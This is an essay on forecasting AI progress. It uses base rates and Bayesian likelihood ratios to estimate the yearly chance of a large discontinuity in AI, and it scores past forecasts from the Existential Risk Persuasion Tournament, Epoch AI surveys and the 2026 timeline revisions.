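Suppose a field makes 20 discoveries this year, grows by 20 percent a year, and sees 1 percent of its discoveries eventually succeed. If the lag from discovery to success is 17 years, the median for medical treatments whose claims held up, the field would have about 0.009 successes this year, or one every 110 years at the current pace. If the lag is two years, it would have 0.14, or one every seven years. AI research has grown quickly and its successful methods reach users soon, so a forecaster who used the medical lag would expect far too few successes.

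The discussion so far concerns how many discoveries come into use. For jumps in performance, Sempere's estimate is already a yearly rate, about 0.1 percent for a large robust discontinuity in an arbitrary technology. Such jumps are often in the news because there are many technologies. If a thousand independent technologies each had that chance, at least one would jump in 63 percent of years. But AI is only one technology, or at most a modest number of them, so the same rate implies a much lower chance of a jump in AI in any given year.

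### Adjusting the rate for AI

Bayes' rule shows how far new evidence should move a starting estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a jump is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if no jump is coming. Suppose 60 percent of technologies about to jump had just received a surge of investment, compared with 10 percent of other technologies. A surge of investment would then multiply the odds of a jump by six.

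Sempere did not calculate a likelihood ratio for AI, but his figures imply one. He put the chance that AI will have a large robust discontinuity at some point at 30 percent, up from about 10 percent for an arbitrary technology. If AI is that kind of technology, he gave it a 2 percent chance per year, up from 1 percent:

0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, or 0.6% a year

old odds = 0.001 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.001

new odds = 0.006 ÷ 0.994 ≈ 0.006

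So he treated what he knew about AI as worth a factor of about six. Over ten years, his figures give AI a 5.5 percent chance of such a jump, compared with about 1 percent for an arbitrary technology:

0.30 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 5.5%

He left a 70 percent chance that AI never jumps in this way, so the total probability of a jump can't exceed 30 percent over any period. His assumptions give 19 percent after 50 years, whereas applying 0.6 percent every year would give 26 percent.

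Sempere wrote that he had not made the adjustment "in a principled way" and that it might change substantially with more thought. One of his reasons was that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the previous largest language model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months earlier.

Shah disagreed. He pointed out that OpenAI already knew how performance improved with size, built a bigger model to see whether the pattern would continue, and found that it did. If he is right, GPT-3 was about as likely to appear whether or not AI is prone to jumps, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and it should hardly have moved the estimate.

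Another reader replied that GPT-3 could have been on trend at predicting text and still jumped in reasoning or writing code, and that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. This is a reason to change the starting rate rather than the likelihood ratio. If ten abilities matter and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of jumping in a year, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one will.

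Sempere also noted that his probabilities might hold only while humans do the research. If the chance of a jump is proportional to the amount of research, and AI doubles that amount, his estimate rises from 0.6 percent to about 1.2 percent a year. That is still low, partly because it covers only jumps equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier pace. A forecaster worried about smaller jumps needs a higher starting rate, which nobody has measured.

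### The starting class matters more than the evidence

Because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, a tenfold change in either has the same effect. Which one matters more depends on how much reasonable people could disagree about each. This table gives the yearly chance of a large robust jump for three starting rates and three likelihood ratios:

| Starting rate | How someone might arrive at it | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 6 | Ratio of 20 |
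|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Sempere's rate, counting from a technology's first mention | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | Sempere's main estimate | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 1% | Ten important abilities at 0.1% each | 1% | 5.7% | 17% |

The choice of starting rate changes the answer by a factor of about 95 when the likelihood ratio is six, while the choice of likelihood ratio changes it by a factor of 20 when the starting rate is 0.1 percent. Over ten years, the chance of a jump ranges from 0.1 percent for the lowest figure in the table to 84 percent for the highest.

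The evidence would matter as much as the reference class if forecasters could justify likelihood ratios of 100. That would require a sign that usually appears before a jump and almost never otherwise. AI Impacts found only ten events that caused large robust jumps, which is too few to establish such a sign.

A forecaster who can't choose between the starting rates can average the results. Equal weights on the three rates, with a ratio of six, give about 2 percent a year. Nearly 90 percent of that comes from the highest rate, so a class that the forecaster considers only fairly plausible can account for most of the forecast.

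It is also easy to count a fact twice, once in choosing the class and again in the likelihood ratio. Suppose that 4 of 50 past technologies jumped. Heavy investment preceded 3 of those 4 jumps, but 9 of the other 46 technologies also had heavy investment. A forecaster can start from all 50 and then adjust for investment:

odds = (4/46) × (3/4 ÷ 9/46) = 1/3, or a 25% chance

Forecasters can also start from the 12 technologies with heavy investment, of which 3 jumped, and get 25 percent directly. Applying the likelihood ratio as well would give 56 percent, which is wrong because it counts AI's funding twice.

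Other people's forecasts can also lead to double counting. Mowshowitz says that many people, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project, reconsidered their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who treats three such revisions as independent evidence, each worth a factor of three, would multiply their odds by 27. But if all three rest on the METR assessment alone, the right factor is closer to three.

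### How cautious forecasters have done

The best test of cautious forecasting about AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which was held before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that it ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate change, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

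Both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened on four measures:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
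| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four outcomes was at most 2.3 percent, the probability of the least likely one. It would have been about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes had been independent, but they were linked, because better language models raised all the scores.

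The results favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but how strongly depends on whether the four results are independent. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 4 for each measure. If the results are independent, the four ratios multiply to about 65, but if they were really one surprise, the right figure is closer to 3.

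The same caution made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress on AI, where their forecasts were closer to the outcome. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

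Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

### Where the errors came from

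Forecasts that wrongly expected AI to fall well below its trend are poor evidence against the low base rate of jumps. If jumps are rare, a forecaster should normally expect a trend to continue, which for AI would have meant predicting rapid progress. A prediction that AI will fall well below its trend needs separate support.

Extending AI's own trend would have helped, but not enough. Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. In October 2022, someone with access to such an index would have expected a gain of 22 points by July 2025:

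8 × 2.75 = 22

The actual gain at those rates was about 31 points:

(8 × 1.5) + (15 × 1.25) ≈ 31

The trend would therefore have predicted about 70 percent of the progress. The rest came from a change in the rate, which a forecaster could have missed even if they were right that jumps are rare.

Shorter-term forecasts by people who follow AI closely have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. They overestimated progress on a test of fixing software and underestimated it on a test of using a computer. Their largest error was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they forecast 62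 percent and AI reached 82 percent. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend.

People who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better in this survey than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was not statistically significant. So people with a cautious view of the long term could still forecast the next year well. But the survey covered only one year, while the tournament's AI questions covered nearly three, which left more time for the rate of progress to change.

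Over the following year, AI progressed faster than even optimists had predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores forecasts from the past 18 months, including his own. In 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It had reached 94 percent by September 2026.

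Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the capabilities index, a halfway forecast would be 11.5 points a year instead of 15, which is about five points too low after 18 months. His mistake was about which stretch of AI's own history to use as the reference class, and it was defensible at the time. A forecaster with little data on a new trend should usually give the old one some weight, for the same reason that partial pooling gives weight to other fields.

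He also misjudged the shape of the curve. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them by a constant factor rather than add a fixed number of points. If a score goes from 2 to 4 percent and keeps doubling, it reaches 64 percent after four more periods of the same length. A forecaster who expects another two points each period predicts 12 percent. The score seems to have jumped only because the forecaster extended it in a straight line.

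AI researchers made these errors too. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November, about 28 years before their median date. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and that their earlier estimates had also been too pessimistic.

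Experts have not always erred in that direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored an older survey of AI researchers and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late. So a forecaster can't simply move all the experts' dates forward.

Forecasts of AI's wider effects did better. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This fits the evidence that organisations take a long time to benefit from new technology. But forecasters underestimated revenue. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion.

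The published scores don't show which past cases the superforecasters had in mind in 2022. Their results are what we would expect if they had used a general rule that new technologies disappoint, which worked for hydrogen and failed for AI. That would mean they chose the wrong reference class, but they could also have looked at AI's own record and expected progress to slow down. The scored AI questions were also about how high a score would be or when AI would pass a milestone, not whether a trend would jump. A forecaster could have done badly on all of them and still be right that ten-year discontinuities are rare.

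The scores are also no guide to whom to trust about the more distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* adds that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI, to long-range questions or to events unlike those of the past. It reports that they gave about a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. In January 2023 another group of skilled forecasters, Samotsvety, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31 percent. The two questions defined AGI differently, and Samotsvety answered after ChatGPT came out, but this can hardly explain the whole gap.

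### Changes of mind in 2026

In November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Sempere, who leads the group according to Longterm Wiki, also estimated a 0.6 percent yearly chance of a large jump in AI. These views are compatible because, if a trend is steep enough, AI can pass human ability without ever rising far above the trend.

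Sentinel's revision is large in years but modest in terms of evidence. Suppose each date is the point by which Sentinel thinks superhuman AI is as likely as not, and that the chance is the same every year until then. If the date is five years away, the yearly chance is 13 percent, and if it is two years away, the chance is 29 percent:

1 − 0.5^(1/5) ≈ 13%

1 − 0.5^(1/2) ≈ 29%

That changes the odds by a factor of about 2.8, less than half of Sempere's factor for AI. The revision also can't be scored as an error yet, because neither date has passed. If superhuman AI arrives in 2031, the old date will have been more accurate.

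Less cautious forecasters have also changed their minds, in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for AGI and similar milestones moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved one of his dates earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date was for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up research as much as their *AI 2027* scenario had predicted for five months later.

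Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, since the companies had already been describing their faster progress. But he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research arriving that year at somewhat under 50 percent.

Small changes in the inputs can greatly change dates based on AI's own trend. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to four. Ten doublings would then take 40 months instead of 55. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to replace software engineers from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or another six months.
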